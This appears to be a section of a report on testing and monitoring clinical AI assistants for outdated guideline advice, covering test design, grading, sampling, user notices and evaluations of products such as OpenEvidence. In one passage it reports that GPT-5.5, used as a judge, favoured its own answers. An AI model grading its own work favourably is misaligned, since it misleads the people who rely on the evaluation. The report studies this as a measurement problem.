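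Each wrong answer points to a different fault. If the model recommends metformin alone in March when given only the old text, it is following expired advice. The test prompt should include the end date from the record, as a real prompt would. If the model still recommends metformin alone with that date in the prompt, only the filter on validity intervals protects users.

If the model has only the new text and applies it in February, it ignores start dates and might also treat a draft as final. If it still recommends metformin alone in March, it is answering from memory instead of the text. An answer that leaves out "modified-release" or the patients the advice covers is missing part of the revision. If the model has both the old and new texts and chooses the wrong one, either the dates are missing from the prompt or the model doesn't use them.

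An assistant restricted to retrieved passages should report that it found nothing when it is given no text, so any drug name in its answer must come from training. The operator should also run the no-text version without that restriction to find out what the model learned in training. A model that learned the old advice would probably give it with or without the old document, so its error doesn't show that the document was the cause.

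All eight prompts bypass the search, so the operator then has to ask the same question through the complete assistant, in several wordings, including one with "first-line", which favours the old recommendation. If the model passes with hand-picked text but the assistant fails, the fault is in the index, the filter or the ranking. A few questions about neighbouring recommendations that NICE did not change would show whether the update has made other answers worse.

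### Grading the test

Software can grade whether answers are current if it has both the old and the new advice to compare them with. Ahmed and colleagues' automatic judge used this comparison to sort answers into current, outdated and unclear. A second judge from a different model family almost always agreed with it on 840 medical answers (kappa 0.93). Two PhD students who labelled 200 answers agreed on only 76% of them (kappa 0.62), and a third person settled the other 48.

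Asking a model to pick the better answer without a reference answer works much less well. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had three models and 149 physicians compare the same pairs of answers from four AI systems. The models usually agreed with the physicians on which system was best but not on how the others ranked, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. A panel of all three models did no better. A model that judges from memory may also have learned the outdated advice that the test is meant to catch.

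An error-free test on a small update is weak evidence that the assistant's answers are current. If an update changes 30 recommendations and the assistant gets all 30 right, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 changed recommendations without an error, so the operator should pool results from many updates. Repeating a question shows whether the answer varies from run to run, but it doesn't count as a new case.

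When a test fails, it is safer to block the old text, post a notice linking to the issuer's page, and hold back the new text until the fault is fixed than to go back to the previous version, as is usual in software. Going back would restore medical advice that the issuer has just replaced. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* proposes a similar hold for new trials, with promising evidence kept in "quarantine" until a group of clinicians, pharmacists, informaticians and methodologists approves, restricts or rejects it. The proposed rollback pathway is useful for undoing an editor's mistake, but not when the replacement was correct.

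### Why a fixed test set goes stale

The reference answers in a test set go out of date, as other medical advice does. At the 8% first-year rate from the Spanish study, 40 of 500 answers would be wrong after a year. An assistant that had kept up perfectly would then score 92%, while one whose corpus was frozen when the test was written would score 100%, so an operator who relied on the score would pick the outdated assistant.

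Test questions can also get easier over time, because newer models may have learned the answers in training. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on 33 medical reversals that predated the models' training by years, and on more recent ones. All 12 did almost perfectly on the old reversals, but on the recent ones GPT-4o's accuracy was 76% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 87%. The more likely explanation is that the models had learned the old reversals in training, though the recent questions may have been harder. When an operator moves to a newer model, the new model may therefore answer from memory questions that were written to test retrieval.

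Updating the questions solves both problems but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Ahmed and colleagues keep a fixed, numbered snapshot of their benchmark for published results and plan to add new reversals and effective dates in later versions, with a change log. An operator could keep one frozen set for comparing software and one current set for deciding whether an update can go live. If each question in the current set is linked to the identifier of the recommendation it tests, the system can flag the question for revision when that recommendation's record is closed. The old answer should stay in the set as the right answer for earlier dates.

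The operator should also save the source text when writing the question. Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals and succeeded for only 39. The other 48 blocked the software or were unavailable.

### Checking real answers

Tests cover only the changes the operator knows about, so somebody also has to check a sample of the answers users receive. Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. If 1% of answers are outdated, a reviewer has to read about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of finding an outdated one. The operator will find more outdated answers by sampling heavily from the fast tier and from topics that changed in the last few months. The sample should include replies in which the assistant found no relevant guidance, since those can reveal a recommendation that an editor closed by mistake.

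Reviewers need the current recommendation next to the answer. Otherwise, a doctor who knows only the old advice will mark an outdated answer as correct. Even specialists often disagree about answers in their own field. In Feng and colleagues' study, two physicians rating the same pair gave matching verdicts about three-quarters of the time, and their agreement on how easy an answer was to verify was barely better than chance (kappa 0.09).

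For changes the operator has recorded, searching the log of answers is more efficient than sampling. When an editor closes a recommendation, software can list every answer that used it and separate those given before the advice changed from those given after. If the editor entered the February diabetes change a week late and the assistant gets ten such questions a day, about 70 answers were wrong when users received them. The earlier answers were right at the time, though some of the doctors who received them may still want to know that the advice has changed. The log has to include every passage in the prompt, because a model can rely on a passage without citing it. Such a log can't identify answers that come from the model's memory, so only sampling can find those.

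### Telling the users

Publishers of living reviews and guidelines already issue notices that an operator can copy, such as Cochrane's "What's New" notes, the short alerts in *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the highlighted trial results in the Australian COVID-19 guideline. All these notices are attached to the document, so a doctor who read last month's version sees them only by going back. The operator of an assistant usually knows who received which answer and can write to them:

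> On 20 February you asked which drug to prescribe first for type 2 diabetes, and the answer recommended metformin alone. NICE had replaced that advice on 18 February and now recommends modified-release metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor for most patients. Please check any prescription based on that answer.

Doctors who get too many update messages will stop reading them. An individual message makes sense if the answer was wrong when the doctor received it or if the change concerns safety. Other major changes can go into a periodic summary, and minor ones need no message.

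At least one product, OpenEvidence, emails users about updates to questions they have asked before, according to Philip and Kurian (2026). They don't explain what triggers an email or whether it tells the doctor that an earlier answer was wrong. People can also use a limited version of OpenEvidence without an account (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026). The company presumably can't email those users, so any operator with anonymous users also needs a public list of corrections.

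Users should be able to report errors too. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its independent reporting network to problems that healthcare providers have with AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports will probably catch dramatic errors more often than outdated advice, which looks normal to anyone who hasn't heard of the change.

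### Which date to show

A date beside an answer is useful only if it shows when the content was last updated. Martyniuk and McNeil put the same question about cervical screening to OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature on 15 April and 13 May 2026. Each report showed the date it was generated, which doesn't indicate how old the evidence is. The matching UpToDate article showed when its editors had last updated the topic, 26 March 2026. That date is more useful, although it doesn't show which recommendation changed.

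The age of an answer's references is a poor measure of whether the answer is current. About half of OpenEvidence's references were from the past two years, compared with 22% of UpToDate's 74. OpenEvidence may be more up to date, or UpToDate may also cite older trials that still support the advice.

The April report had 13 references and the May report had 23. Only five of the extra ten were from the past two years, and the oldest reference was from 2017 in May, compared with 2018 in April, so at least some of the difference must come from the search returning different papers, not from new evidence. The librarians note that the same question can produce different results on different days, computers or accounts, so a user can't tell a real change in the evidence from ordinary variation.

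A better label would give the dates when the recommendation came into force, when the evidence was last searched, and when someone last compared the stored text with the issuer's. For the diabetes answer, it could read "NICE, in force since 18 February 2026; evidence search before August 2025; checked against NICE's site on 2 March 2026".

### What studies of deployed products measured

Doctors use these products far more than anyone checks them for outdated advice. The largest study of their use is *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, which Patel, Finlayson and colleagues published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covers 952,008 American clinicians who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.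 A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis.

The *JAMA* study didn't measure whether answers were current or accurate. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that a language model sorted the questions by topic and purpose. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, reports that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the JAMA Network licenses content to it.

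The usage figures show how much it matters to keep answers current. If a third of all the questions concerned treatment, that is about 90 million questions, and if 1% of the answers to them were outdated, there would be about 900,000 outdated answers. Nobody has published the actual share of outdated answers. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field, where a doctor is least likely to know that the advice has changed.

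*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a comparison that Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The team tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, with three AI models grading the answers. Reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and their ratings also favored the general models.

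The physicians rated correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, but not currency, so an outdated answer would have lost marks only if the physician knew the newer advice. UpToDate criticised the study for lacking a rigorous clinical reference standard. Dated reference answers would have let graders check for old advice. Separately, OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction, but Oermann stands by the study.

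Feng and colleagues found the opposite on 620 real questions from OpenEvidence's users. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on accuracy to those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with wins exceeding losses by 25 percentage points. OpenEvidence emailed the surveys and, according to Spichak, paid the physicians. Currency was not among the five criteria in this study either. The closest criterion was source quality, on which OpenEvidence had its largest lead (39 points), but the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations.

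Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published an audit of OpenEvidence in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. They asked it specific questions about drugs and found wrong doses for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high one. The tool also answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that didn't apply to it. These are errors in reading and matching sources. Neither UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) nor *Article of Interest* (2026), from Wisconsin's health librarians (WHSLA), mentions a test for outdated advice. The errors still matter for monitoring, because checking only that a cited guideline is current would not catch an answer that misreports the dose in it.

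A smaller evaluation, *Promise or Precaution*, had 11 clinicians in six countries rate OpenEvidence's answers on ten common conditions. They judged about 88% completely or almost entirely accurate. Answers for American users agreed better with management guidelines than answers for users elsewhere. Agreement with guidelines comes close to measuring whether answers are current, but an answer could get a low rating because it relied on an old guideline or on one from the wrong country.

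### What vendors disclose

OpenEvidence promises answers "grounded in the latest research", and its announcements name the publishers that license content to it. Martyniuk and McNeil list the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. A licence shows what the company may use, but not how soon a revised guideline reaches the index or whether the old edition is then removed. Martyniuk and McNeil's section on currency covers only these licences and new product features, and gives no update schedule. In their review, Philip and Kurian rate OpenEvidence's citations as "current" and ChatGPT's as "not current", but they used only a few questions and don't explain how they decided.

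A hospital can ask a vendor the longest a revised guideline can take to appear in answers, how the product treats replaced and retracted texts, and whether users learn of past errors. It can also measure the delay without the vendor's help by picking a few guideline changes with known dates, asking the product the same questions several times a day, and noting when the answers consistently follow the new advice. This test measures the delay doctors experience, but it can't show whether the index or the model caused it.
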